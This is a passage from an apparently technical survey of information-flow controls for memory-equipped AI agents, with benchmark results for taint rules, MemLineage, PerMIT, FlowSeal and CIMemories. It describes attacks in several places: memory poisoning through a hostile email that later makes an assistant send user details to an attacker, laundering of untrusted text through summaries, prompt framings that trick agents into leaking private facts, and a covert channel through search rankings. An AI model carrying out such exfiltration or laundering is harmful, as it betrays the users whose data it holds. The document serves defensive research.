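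Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. Information was supposed to flow from the source to the sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It mostly missed flows in which repeated paraphrasing had weakened the resemblance to the source. Most false alarms were outputs that were on the same subject as the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. NeuroTaint also follows items stored in one session and used in another, which requires keeping labels with the memory.

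A baseline modelled on Fides found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. It treated any path from a source to a sink as evidence of a flow, which is right for a conservative defence but produces too many false alarms for a good detector.

Real flows would be much rarer in practice than in this benchmark. Suppose one message in a hundred carried a forbidden fact, and NeuroTaint's rates stayed the same. It would correctly flag about 0.9 messages in a hundred and wrongly flag about 7.9, so roughly nine alerts in ten would be false. NeuroTaint also runs after the agent has acted, so Olga could use it to find out how f1 reached Bob, but not to stop the message.

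Graded labels record how much of an item reached the output, not just whether any of it did. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) describes a model call as a channel whose capacity ranges from zero, when the output does not depend on the input, to full, when the output preserves all of it. A label could then record that a reply reveals a lot about f2 and almost nothing about f1, and a policy could release the reply to Bob if the amount for f1 was below some limit.

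*GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. The software slightly changes the numbers that represent one part of the prompt inside the model, then calculates how much the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. A large shift means that this part had a strong influence. The measure is the mutual information between the small change and the output. Computing this requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model usually doesn't have. The measure also covers only small changes, and the model might react differently to a much larger one, such as replacing "medical leave" with "free all March".

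Such an estimate can miss a flow, so its usefulness depends on how often that happens. *Sightline* argues that a method which drops labels is reliable only if its miss rate is also reported. Even an accurate rate is an average over some set of tasks, and an attacker could look for the exceptions. Estimates are better for choosing which messages Olga should review than for replacing the check at the sink. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) similarly keeps its release check in ordinary code, outside the agent's model.

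Limiting the possible replies gives a firm upper bound on the leak instead of an estimate. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, whatever the model does, provided that the software always returns one of the two answers and Bob learns nothing from the timing. Bob could still identify the month of Alice's leave, which has twelve possible values, with four well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A limit on each message would not prevent this, so the software would need to keep a running total of what each person had learned about each item.

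## Labels on summaries and other derived memories

Taint tracking labels everything the agent writes during a turn. If the agent saves some of that text, the software has to save the label with it, because the next turn starts with a new prompt. Messages are simple to label because the messaging service records who was in the conversation, but there is no such record for a summary of several conversations.

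This time, the nightly job merges f1 and f2 into the line "Launch in May, Alice on medical leave in March." The job runs outside any conversation, so the software can't look up who was present. If it copies the audience of f2, Bob can see the line and learn about the leave. Including everyone who can see either fact gives the same three people and the same leak. If the software stores no audience, a search that checks only labelled items will return the line to anyone.

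### Four treatments of a derived item

Liu allows four treatments, and the software must apply one of them whenever it saves something it has made from other items.

| Treatment | What the agent stores from f1 and f2 | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| One item per audience | A note about the leave and a separate note about the launch | Olga and Alice see the first; Olga, Alice and Bob see the second |
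| Intersection | The combined line | Olga and Alice |
| Explicit release | The combined line, with a permission that covers Bob | Olga, Alice and, once somebody approves it, Bob |
| Suppression | Nothing | Nobody |

The first treatment suits facts that make sense on their own. It is safe only if the job runs once for each audience, so that the model writes each note only from items that everyone in that audience may see. The call that writes the note for Olga and Alice may still read f2, since both may see it. They can then have the complete account, while Bob has the launch date.

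Some conclusions need both facts, such as "Alice will be back in time to run the launch." The software then uses the intersection, as it would for a reply built from both facts. For a derived item d with sources S,

A(d) = ⋂ A(s), taken over all s in S.

The drawback is lasting label creep, because once a profile includes private remarks from two people, it stays restricted to Olga.

Explicit release of an item requires an authenticated decision about that item, so a summary never inherits a release from its sources. If Alice lets the agent tell Bob about f1, a summary of f1 and f2 made the next day still has only Olga and Alice as its audience. Otherwise Bob could keep reading about Alice's leave in the summary after she withdrew her permission.

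Suppression is for items without a complete list of sources. In Liu's design, ordinary code lists the records it passed to the model, and the model cannot change that list. If the list is incomplete, the software either does not store the item or sets it aside where no search can use it.

Liu compared intersection with suppression in eight cases, covering four kinds of derivation in each of two memory systems. The derived item was available in all eight cases under intersection and in none under suppression. This is little more than a check that the code works, because intersection stores the item by design and suppression stores nothing. The test doesn't show how often an intersection leaves enough readers to be useful, or whether people get better answers from it. Under intersection, a search ranked the item first in only four of the eight cases. In the separate trial with an existing agent's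 memory, the agent wrongly declined to answer in three scenarios, one of which tested intersection.

### Graph summaries without origins

A knowledge graph can store an audience with each link. But some graph memories also keep a short description of each person, which a model rewrites as new facts arrive. The description of Alice might read, "Wrote the launch checklist. Away in March for medical reasons." If the software keeps only the text, nobody can tell which sources it came from.

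The software therefore can't work out the intersection. Only Olga is certain to belong to every source's audience, so {Olga} is the only safe label. This is why Liu's first system withheld such descriptions from everyone else. A model could guess where each sentence came from, but a wrong guess would release a private fact with a label that looked valid.

The loss is limited because the agent can still use individual links that Bob may see. An operator could also keep a separate description for each audience. Liu's later system lets different audiences share a person's entry in the graph only for identification. The entry records that two messages concern the same Alice, while every fact about her is stored in an item with its own audience.

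### Deleting a source

If Alice asks the agent to forget f1, deleting her message leaves the combined line in place, along with anything the agent has since made from it. Such failures could explain some of the deleted facts that agents revealed in the *GATEMEM* tests. Liu also cites Chen and colleagues, who found traces of deleted data in derived layers of memory.

The full version of Liu's rule therefore has two conditions. An item m may enter the prompt for turn C at time t only if

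Current(m, t), and V(C) ⊆ A for some authorised audience A of m.

The authorised audiences are the original audience and any added by an explicit release. Current(m, t) holds if the software has a complete record of m's direct and indirect sources, and if m and all those sources are still valid. Once Alice deletes f1, the combined line and every later summary that used it fail this condition. The software can detect this only if it recorded each item's sources when it created the item. Searching for similar wording afterwards would miss a summary that had changed "medical leave" to "needs cover".

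The same condition also helps keep summaries accurate. If the launch moves again, to June, the new date replaces f2, and every summary that used the May date is excluded.

Large profiles often become invalid. Suppose a profile has 200 sources, each with an independent 1% chance of changing or disappearing in a given month. The chance that the profile remains valid for the month is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The operator has to keep rebuilding it, and must do so from the surviving sources rather than the old text, which still contains the deleted fact.

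Liu did not evaluate revocation as a defence, but did measure how long it takes to retire an item. The median time was less than a millisecond, in a store of 67 records on a laptop-class machine. Retirement makes an item unusable but doesn't erase its text from the disk, and it doesn't affect what Bob has already read.

### Trust marks that outlast a session

Labels can also record how far the agent should trust a stored item. This matters when an attacker plants text that takes effect much later. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) simulated an email assistant that reads a hostile message and saves part of it to memory. When the user later mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the search returns the saved text, and the assistant may follow it and send the user's details to the attacker. Defences that monitor only the session in which the email arrived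 miss the leak, because the details are sent in a later session.

One of the defences they tested uses a single mark, "tainted", and four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads from an untrusted source, such as the inbox, or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
3. Anything the agent saves during a tainted session is tainted too.
4. The software blocks every outgoing action in a tainted session.

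The planted text came from an untrusted source, so the first session was already tainted when the agent saved it, and the memory received the mark under rule 3. Retrieving that memory taints any later session under rule 1, and rule 4 prevents a tainted session from sending outgoing messages. The planted memory therefore cannot cause an outgoing message in a later session. The same argument covers a summary of the planted memory, because the agent must retrieve the memory to write one, which taints the session.

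The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as percentages, when 100 harmless sessions separate the hostile email from the sensitive conversation. Task success is the average over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Type of memory | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with rules | Task success, no defence | Task success, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes kept by the model | 85 | 0 | 74 | 51 |
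| Facts extracted by a model (Mem0) | 80 | 0 | 94 | 65 |
| Searchable transcripts | 85 | 0 | 99 | 71 |
| Recent history in the prompt | 100 | 0 | 86 | 57 |

The averages don't show that the rules made two of the seven kinds of task impossible. Both required the assistant to send a reply after reading the inbox. A user who mostly asks questions would hardly notice, but one who relies on the assistant to answer messages would find it useless.

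Das and colleagues also tried saving nothing once untrusted data had entered a session. Average task success was almost the same, at 54% to 71%, and at most 5% of attacks succeeded. But this defence broke different tasks, those that required the assistant to remember something from a session where it had read email. Storing the memory with a mark lets the assistant recall it later, but then prevents sending.

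Marking the whole session as tainted spreads the taint quickly. Suppose a tenth of all stored entries are tainted and each search returns ten entries at random. About 65% of searches would then return at least one tainted entry and block sending for the rest of the session. Whatever the agent saved afterwards would also be tainted, so the tainted share would grow.

The proof also assumes that the software applies the mark everywhere. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with other models and found that two of 20 attacks on GLM-5 got past the rules with each of two memory types. The rules were sound, but the code didn't update the component that the outgoing mail check consulted. In all four successful runs, the email search tool had recorded the untrusted read in a different component. It isn't clear from the logs whether a stored memory triggered the messages.

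### Laundering through consolidation

Das and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an agent that moves tainted content into an untainted memory. A nightly job could do this even without an attacker. Suppose a newsletter in Olga's inbox speculates that the launch will slip to June. If the job reads the stored email directly, outside any session that tracks taint, it might write "The launch is in June" in the agent's own notes. The agent would later read this as something it had established itself.

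Researchers call this laundering, and Liu cites three papers on versions of it. Zhan and colleagues found that consolidation can keep a claim while dropping the restrictions attached to its source. Xu and colleagues found that consolidation can rewrite outside observations as the user's own history. Cerruti and colleagues found that the model writing the memory can invent permissions that other agents then act on.

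A digital signature on each memory can't expose a summary of untrusted text, because the agent did write the summary. Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested three scripted attacks in *Memlineage*. In the first, an unknown writer added an entry. In the second, the text arrived by a route the agent accepts, and in the third, the agent's own summarising hid where the text came from. All three succeeded without a defence, and signatures stopped only the first. Their system, MemLineage, stopped all three by using signatures and also recording which entries each new one came from.

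MemLineage gives every entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) and gives every link from a parent p to a new entry c a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates the parent's influence. The new entry takes the worst level among parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max trust(p), taken over parents with w(p, c) > τ.

If a chain starts with an untrusted entry and every link exceeds the threshold, the last entry is also untrusted. The proof goes link by link, since each parent's level counts towards the maximum for the next entry. The agent can still recall the untrusted entry, but the software refuses sensitive actions that depend on it.

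The main weakness is in how the weights are set. In the main tests, every entry the model had read counted fully, as in the conservative form of taint tracking within a turn, which is safe but marks too many entries. A second model can estimate the weights instead, but repeated summarising may then weaken the mark until it is lost. Ouyang and Hou give an example in which the first link has weight 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fifth link has weight 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the chain breaks there, and the laundering succeeds because an entry with no strong parent counts as trusted by default. They set the threshold at 0.1 for chains of five steps. An operator can also change the default to untrusted, but this causes more false alarms.

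The scripted attacks show that the mechanism works as designed, but they give little evidence of how often laundering succeeds against a real model. Ouyang and Hou also ran a two-session test with live models, in which the agent summarised an outside document and later retrieved only the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

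### Labels for single items and confirmed copies

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that works out which parts of a conversation support each new memory and combines only the labels of those parts. Suppose a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web page (untrusted and public). A single label for the whole session would be untrusted and secret, and every memory from the session would inherit both restrictions. Under AgentKernel's design, a memory based only on the preference stays trusted and public.

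This depends on tracing each memory to the right parts. Zou and colleagues accept that hostile text could blur the boundaries and make the labels too weak. Session labels avoid that risk. As with MemLineage's weights, the difficulty is that the model had read everything before it wrote the memory. Letting it read only the permitted sources for each note, as in Liu's first treatment, avoids having to guess which parts it used but takes more calls.

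Untrusted content can also become trusted again after a check. In PerMIT, a summary of untrusted memory stays untrusted, and the model that plans the agent's actions receives only a name for it, much as in Fides. A user or a checking model can then approve the exact text for one particular tool. The software makes a trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged. Jiang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool.

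When the agent's own model did the checking, no attack succeeded on the four main models tested. The agents completed 83% to 93% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 25% to 67% under the tainting rules, though PerMIT also searches memory differently, which may account for part of that gap. The checker rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests. Its judgement wasn't tested hard, since at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything. In real use the guarantee depends on sound approvals, and Olga might well stop reading the requests after the first fifty.

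### Audience labels and trust labels on the same note

Confidentiality and trust labels need the same record of which sources each summary was derived from. In both cases, a summary takes the strictest label of its sources, but the rules otherwise differ.

| | Audience label | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| Label of a combined item | People in every source's audience | Lowest trust of any source |
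| Safe label if the sources are unknown | Owner only | Untrusted |
| Latest point for the check | Before the model reads the item | Before the agent relies on it |
| Who can relax it | Somebody entitled to release the fact | Somebody who has checked the content |

Suppose the agent combines f1 with the newsletter's guess about June in a note. The note is restricted to Olga and Alice, and it is untrusted. If Olga confirms the June date, the note can become trusted, but Bob still may not see it. Bob can see it if Alice agrees that he may know about her leave, though her agreement doesn't make the date more reliable. A system with one label for both access and trust would have to treat Olga's confirmation as permission to tell Bob. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, agents building a shared store of knowledge kept these decisions separate. An agent first checked that an entry was safe,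 then screened it for private information, and then had to consent to publishing that exact text.

The checks come at different points because the harms occur at different points. Once f1 is in a prompt whose answer Bob will read, the software depends on the model not to reveal it. An untrusted note in Olga's prompt does no harm as long as the agent treats it as unverified. Blocking outgoing actions prevents only some of the harm, because the agent could still tell Olga as fact that the launch is in June.

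A trust label can't replace an audience label. If Olga's software treats her colleagues' messages as trusted, f1 is untainted, and the rules in *Trojan Hippo Bench* would let the agent send it to Bob.

Trust labels also become harder to define when several people share an agent. Jiang and colleagues trust whatever the user types, which is reasonable when the agent has only one user. In the project channel, Bob types too, and he may be wrong about the launch date. Olga's software would need to record whose statement each memory is based on and decide which subjects to trust that person on.

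## Declassification and judging whether a disclosure is appropriate

If Alice agrees that Bob may know she is away in March, but not why, the agent needs a way to release part of what the label on f1 protects. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised release of data to people its label excludes. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, point out that many ordinary programs depend on it. A password checker that rejects a login still reveals that the guess was wrong. A salary survey publishes the average of salaries it keeps secret. The hard part is preventing anyone from using the release to extract more than intended.

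### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on declassification by four questions: what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Answering only one of them leaves gaps. For example, if a policy lets a shop record four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and assemble the whole number.

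Alice's permission could answer the four questions like this.

| Question | Alice's answer | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What | The dates of her absence | The agent adds that the leave is medical |
| Who | Only Alice can approve the release | Bob tells the agent that Alice has agreed |
| Where | One short program copies the dates to the team calendar | The model paraphrases f1 in a reply and includes the reason |
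| When | After Olga has approved the leave | Bob hears about leave that Alice may not get |

Identifying what a disclosure reveals is harder than it looks. Sabelfeld and Sands note that releasing a coded version of a secret amounts to releasing the secret if the code can be reversed. If the team calendar uses a separate colour for medical leave, Bob can infer the reason for an absence from the entry's colour, even if the text doesn't mention it.

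They also propose a principle called non-occlusion, under which a permitted release must not hide other leaks. A badly written rule might allow any message that contains an approved release. Bob could then receive "Alice is away in March for surgery", even though only the dates were approved.

### Whose permission counts

When an item combines facts from several people, the software needs a record of who may release it. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) put this record in the item's label, which contains a separate policy for each person whose data went into the item. Each policy lists the readers that person accepts. Myers and Liskov call the people whose data was used "owners", but "controllers" is clearer here because Olga is already the owner.

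Suppose Alice controls f1 and Carol controls f3. An item made from both has the label

{Alice: Alice, Olga; Carol: Carol, Olga}.

Only Olga may read the item, because she is the only person on every list. A plain audience label would also restrict the item to her, but it would not record who must agree to a wider release. Under Myers and Liskov's rules, Alice can add Bob to her list, but he can't read the item until Carol adds him to hers. Olga can read everything but can't release any of it, because she is only a reader. A company might prefer to give her control of some items, which the labels can also express.

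Myers and Liskov illustrate the rules with a medical study. Researchers analyse patients' records using a statistics package that contains its makers' private database. The result carries both the researchers' and the makers' policies, and at first only the makers can read it. The makers remove their restriction so that the researchers can read the result, and the researchers then remove theirs to publish it. Each party gives up only its own protection. Publication is still acceptable only if the study has too many patients for anyone to work out facts about any one of them, and the labels can't be used to check this.

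### Releases that Bob can steer

Bob can't approve a release, but he can choose his questions. Robust declassification, which Sabelfeld and Sands credit to Zdancewic and Myers, requires that someone who interferes with a system learn no more than someone who only watches it. Let view(M, a) be what Bob sees when the agent has memory M and he behaves in way a. For all memories M and M′ that differ only in secrets, and all ways of behaving a and a′,

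if view(M, a) = view(M′, a), then view(M, a′) = view(M′, a′).

Suppose M records medical leave in March and M′ records a holiday that month. If Bob only reads the team calendar, the two look the same. If he asks whether to send a get-well card and the agent answers "yes" with M and "no" with M′, he has extracted the reason by asking, so the release is not robust.

Taken strictly, the condition also forbids the agent from telling Bob, when he asks, that Alice is away, because he would learn this only by asking. The agent could satisfy the condition by putting the dates in the calendar without waiting for a question. Alternatively, Olga could use a weaker version, qualified robustness, which allows outsiders limited influence over what the system releases.

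Robustness alone is not enough. An agent that told everyone the reason for Alice's leave, whatever they did, would be robust, because Bob would gain nothing by interfering. Alice therefore has to specify what the agent may release as well as prevent Bob from steering it.

### Grants on single items

In an audience-labelled memory, the explicit releases that Liu allows are a form of declassification. Each release, called a grant, adds one exact audience to one item.

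The software never merges grants. Suppose Alice lets the agent discuss f1 with Bob and later, in a separate grant, with Carol. In a meeting with both of them, neither grant covers all the viewers, so f1 stays out of the prompt. Merging the grants would allow f1 into a conversation that Alice never approved.

A grant covers a whole item, so adding Bob to f1 would also reveal to him that the leave is medical. The software needs a separate item containing only "Alice is away in March". This item comes from f1, so it starts with f1's audience, and Alice can then approve that exact sentence for Bob. If a model wrote the sentence, she should read it before approving it.

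As with any explicit release, Alice's permission to share the sentence does not extend to items derived from it. A derived item could outlast her permission or reveal more than she approved. For example, if the agent combined her absence with a note about weekly appointments in April, Bob might guess what she had not agreed to share.

Liu's software goes further and either does not store a derived item or sets it aside if one of its sources was available only through a grant. If Bob and the agent used the approved sentence to plan cover for March, the agent could not keep a usable summary of the plan. Alice could avoid this by writing "I'm away in March" in the project channel. That would create a new item whose original audience includes Bob, but she could not take it back by withdrawing a grant.

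### A permitted reader and an improper use

Olga belongs to the audience of f1. If she privately asks the agent to draft Alice's pay review, the audience rule lets it read about the medical leave and suggest a smaller rise because Alice did less in March. Nobody new has learned about the leave, but Alice told Olga about it so that the team could plan around her absence, and Alice could reasonably object to this use of it.

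The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the objection. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the theory as judging whether a flow of information suits the social roles, purpose and norms involved, instead of dividing facts into public and private. The norms concern the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer.

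An audience label records only the recipient. Liu acknowledges this, and the guarantee doesn't cover norms about the kind of information or the terms of sharing. An operator could add a purpose to the label, such as "scheduling only", but then something has to determine the purpose of each turn. If Olga asked who was least available this spring, the agent couldn't tell from the question whether she was planning a rota or a pay review.

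Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions. They thought the reason for a release was clearly important, but that it should be considered when designing a system, before anyone writes code. That works for a salary survey, which has one purpose. But a general agent gets a new purpose with almost every request, so a person or a system has to determine the reason for a release while the agent is running.

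### A test of models' judgement

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge whether a disclosure is appropriate. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 facts covering subjects such as health, money, work and relationships, and paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or explaining symptoms to an emergency room. For each task, the model received all the person's facts in its prompt and had to write the message.

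For an average task, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. GPT-5 labeled the facts by answering ten times as each of three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned. The researchers scored a fact only when all the answers agreed, so the test leaves out cases on which reasonable people might differ.

The table gives results for five of the eight models. Violations are the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them, across five replies per task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

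| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's 25.1% violation rate counts a fact as leaked if it is disclosed inappropriately in any of its tasks, so it does not mean that a quarter of the messages leaked something. With one reply per task, GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Those numbers are more relevant to an agent that someone uses every day, because a single disclosure to a landlord or an employer can do harm.

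GPT-5 usually recognised which subjects mattered but often went into too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. When explaining a change in productivity to a performance review committee, a task close to Alice's case, it revealed none of the health facts it should have withheld but 20.4% of the schedule facts.

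Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations but also made it leave out more necessary facts. Reasoning was more promising, since a version of Qwen-3 30B that reasons before answering had fewer violations than the ordinary version, with almost no loss of completeness.

All these models are more than a year old. The scoring probably missed some leaks, because a fact counted as revealed only if the message stated it explicitly and in full, so "somebody should cover for Alice" would not have counted. The scoring may also favour GPT-5, whose judgements were used as the standard. Each test involved one person's assistant writing to outsiders, which is simpler than serving Alice, Bob and Carol at once.

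### The case against letting a model guard its own disclosures

The people in CIMemories did not try to trick the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues that when someone does, better judgement is not enough, because the model is the wrong place for the final check. The argument has four steps:

1. A model decides whether to disclose something by reading its prompt, and the person who wants the information can write part of that prompt.
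2. Before the model can apply a privacy rule, it has to recognise that an action would disclose something. It makes this judgement from the same prompt.
3. Anyone who keeps the model from recognising a disclosure gets past every rule that depends on recognition, without having to defeat the rules themselves.
4. The check therefore has to run on every outgoing action, outside the text that this person controls.

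The first step is hard to dispute for an agent that reads messages from several people. One objection to the second is that the model could be instructed to check every outgoing message, whether or not it looks like a disclosure. That would help, but the model might not follow the instruction, and it would still judge each message based on a prompt the other person had influenced. The third step shows that a weakness exists but not how often it matters. A model that was almost never fooled might be good enough for Olga's team, but not for an operator who needs a guarantee.

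The paper's experiments show that the weakness can be serious. In each scenario, the agent held sensitive information about one person, and somebody else tried to get it. One defence gave the agent detailed instructions to verify who was asking, request consent from the person concerned, and wait for a reply from that person's own account. An earlier project had developed these instructions by repeatedly attacking and improving them, and they resisted that project's attacks well.

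The researchers then tried three new types of attack. One presented the disclosure as ordinary shared work, another got the agent to reveal facts through what it left unchanged, and the third put the request and the disclosure in separate channels. The agent now leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items. With simpler instructions that left out the fixed sequence of steps, it leaked less under all three attacks. The detailed procedure began only when the agent recognised a request for information, so the later steps didn't help when it failed to recognise one.

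### FlowSeal's check outside the agent

FlowSeal, the defence the paper proposes, puts a check between the agent and its tools. An operator first registers each sensitive record with the person it concerns and the people allowed to receive it. When the agent tries to write or share something, ordinary code identifies the recipient. It lets messages to approved recipients through and stops those to blocked ones. For anyone else, it looks up which protected records the recipient is not allowed to receive and sends them, with the proposed text, to a separate model. That model is given none of the conversation and must answer only "safe" or "blocked". The agent can also ask the person concerned for permission.

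The table compares FlowSeal with three other defences, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. The output filter is a separate model that screens outgoing messages for unnecessary personal information.

| Defence | Items leaked, earlier attacks | Items leaked, new attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Items released after consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler instructions | 3.4–3.6% | 13.3–54.7% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
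| Detailed instructions | 1.9–3.0% | 43.8–75.6% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Output filter | 18.6–19.2% | 54.2–63.9% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 0–0.3% | 0.5–2.3% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

In the simulations, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items across all eight attacks. In harmless tasks, it did almost as well as the simpler instructions, which did best. With two other models running the agent, it leaked at most 1.9% under the shared-work attack, while the detailed instructions leaked about 60%. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts that the researchers had set up, one attack got 34.7% of the items past a defence in which a model only advised the agent, and none past FlowSeal.

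The output filter also ran outside the agent but performed poorly, so moving the check out of the agent is not enough. The filter looked for messages that seemed to share too much. FlowSeal's checker has an easier task because it compares the text with particular records. It might miss "she'll be back once the stitches are out" in a general search for private information, but is more likely to catch it when comparing the message with f1.

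FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was appropriate. The harmless tasks never required sensitive information, so the 72.4% figure doesn't measure how it handles requests like Bob's. In a separate test where the person concerned was ready to consent, FlowSeal released only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for the others. Its agent asked for permission less often. Even if Alice had been willing to let Bob know the dates, he probably wouldn't have got them.

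Asking for permission can also reveal something. If the agent tells Bob that it has to check with Alice first, he learns that there is something to check. It would be safer to ask her when she shares the fact, before anyone else brings it up.

### Judgement inside a fixed limit

In FlowSeal, code determines when a check takes place, but a model still decides whether a text reveals a record. The paper proves that no protected record reaches an unauthorised person unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let everything through instead, leakage under the shared-work attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. The system therefore needs a model that can tell a harmless message from a revealing one. The facts it missed were mostly ones that the agent had reworded or placed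 inside longer sentences. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless, but they did not test this.

An outside check of this kind would not help with Alice's pay review either. Olga is an approved recipient, so FlowSeal would let the draft through without consulting the checker. Stopping it would require a judgement about the purpose, which fixed labels don't provide.

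Models are also getting better at judging whether a disclosure is appropriate, though even the best model in tests by Gupta and colleagues still sent some restricted facts to the wrong place. Newer models may also be harder to manipulate. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* cites an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a model from four months earlier. But the paper's own attacks use no injected commands, and it tested them only on older models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models would resist them.

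Training can improve judgement directly. Lan and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning correctly about what to share, according to their abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*. After training on only 700 synthetic examples, the models disclosed substantially less inappropriate information and did their tasks as well as before. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark of assistants that use tools. PrivAct, a 2026 method, similarly trains agents to prefer replies that respect privacy.

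Other training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Training a model to be more helpful could make it worse at separating necessary facts from ones inappropriate to share. In one example, the model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An operator who fine-tunes a model to improve customer service would therefore need to retest how it handles private facts.

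The argument for an outside check and the evidence for better models are compatible if the model can only narrow what the labels allow. The audience of f1 would set the outer limit, and only Alice could widen it. Within that limit, the model could judge that medical leave doesn't belong in a pay review and omit it. If it misjudged the purpose, Olga would see a fact she was already entitled to know, but in the wrong context. Alice could reasonably complain, but Bob still wouldn't have learned about her leave.

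## Covert and side channels in shared systems

Bob may learn something about Alice's leave even if f1 never enters his prompt and no outgoing message mentions it. The order of search results, the time a reply takes and the wording of a refusal can depend on what the agent stores for other people. A route like this is a side channel when it reveals information by accident, and a covert channel when somebody deliberately uses it to send information that the rules forbid.

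### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to anyone except the customer. Access control doesn't solve it, because the program needs the data to do its work. A leak is also harder to detect than a calculation error, because the error gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

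Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a program that stores the data until the program's owner calls it, or writes it to the owner's files. Others involve no copying. If a system prevents two programs from opening the same file at once, one program can signal "yes" by opening a file and "no" by leaving it closed, and another can read the signal by trying to open the file. With two more files to show when a bit is ready and when it has arrived, they can pass a message of any length. A program can also signal by working the machine harder, which slows down other programs, or by varying the customer's bill.

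Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for routes that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. He classed files and file locks as storage channels and the bill as a legitimate channel. Researchers now usually call the misuse of storage a covert channel too.

His first condition for confinement is that the program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. An agent with lasting memory breaks this condition by design. Starting each turn with a fresh prompt partly restores it, and audience labels limit what the agent can retrieve from storage, but anything else that lasts between turns can still carry information.

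Lampson proposed that the customer determine in advance what the program sends through the bill and the system load. The customer could work out the bill from published prices, for instance, and the program's owner could accept or reject the job. The operating system could keep the load to a set pattern by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. He acknowledged this could be expensive and suggested limiting the rate of the leak as a cheaper alternative.

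### A ranking leak in numbers

Liu's system did not meet selection noninterference, because the words of items that Bob may not see still counted in the ranking statistics. The search used BM25, a standard formula for keyword ranking that gives rare words more weight. If an index has N items and n of them contain a word, a common version of the formula gives that word the weight

w = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

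Suppose the agent has 1,000 items, and only one contains the word "leave", a note in the project channel about how to request leave. The word's weight is ln(999.5/1.5), or about 6.50. Alice then tells the agent privately about her medical leave. Now two of 1,001 items contain the word, so its weight falls to ln(999.5/2.5), or about 5.99.

Bob's next question leads the agent to search for "leave", "launch" and "schedule". Another note in the channel contains "launch" and "schedule", each of which appears in 43 items. BM25 also adjusts for how often a word occurs in an item and how long the item is, but if each word occurs once and every item has average length, an item's score is the sum of the weights of the search words it contains.

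| Note in the project channel | Matching words | Score without f1 | Score with f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave requests go to Olga" | leave | 6.50 | 5.99 |
| "The launch schedule is in the shared folder" | launch, schedule | 6.18 | 6.19 |

The two notes swap places. If the prompt has room for only one of them, Alice's message changes the answer Bob gets, even though f1 was never in his prompt.

He learns very little from this. If he knows what the order would otherwise have been, he can conclude at most that somebody used the word "leave" where he can't see it. He would learn more from a more unusual word, such as the name of an illness. The same effect can serve as a covert channel. A malicious tool in one conversation can save notes containing only some of a set of agreed words, and an accomplice in another conversation can work out from the rankings which ones it used.

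The remedy is to calculate the statistics only from items that all the current viewers may see. The software doesn't need a separate index for every possible group of viewers. It can store the number of items containing each word for each audience in use, and add up the relevant counts when somebody asks a question. For viewers V,

n(V) = Σ n(A), taken over all audiences A with V ⊆ A,

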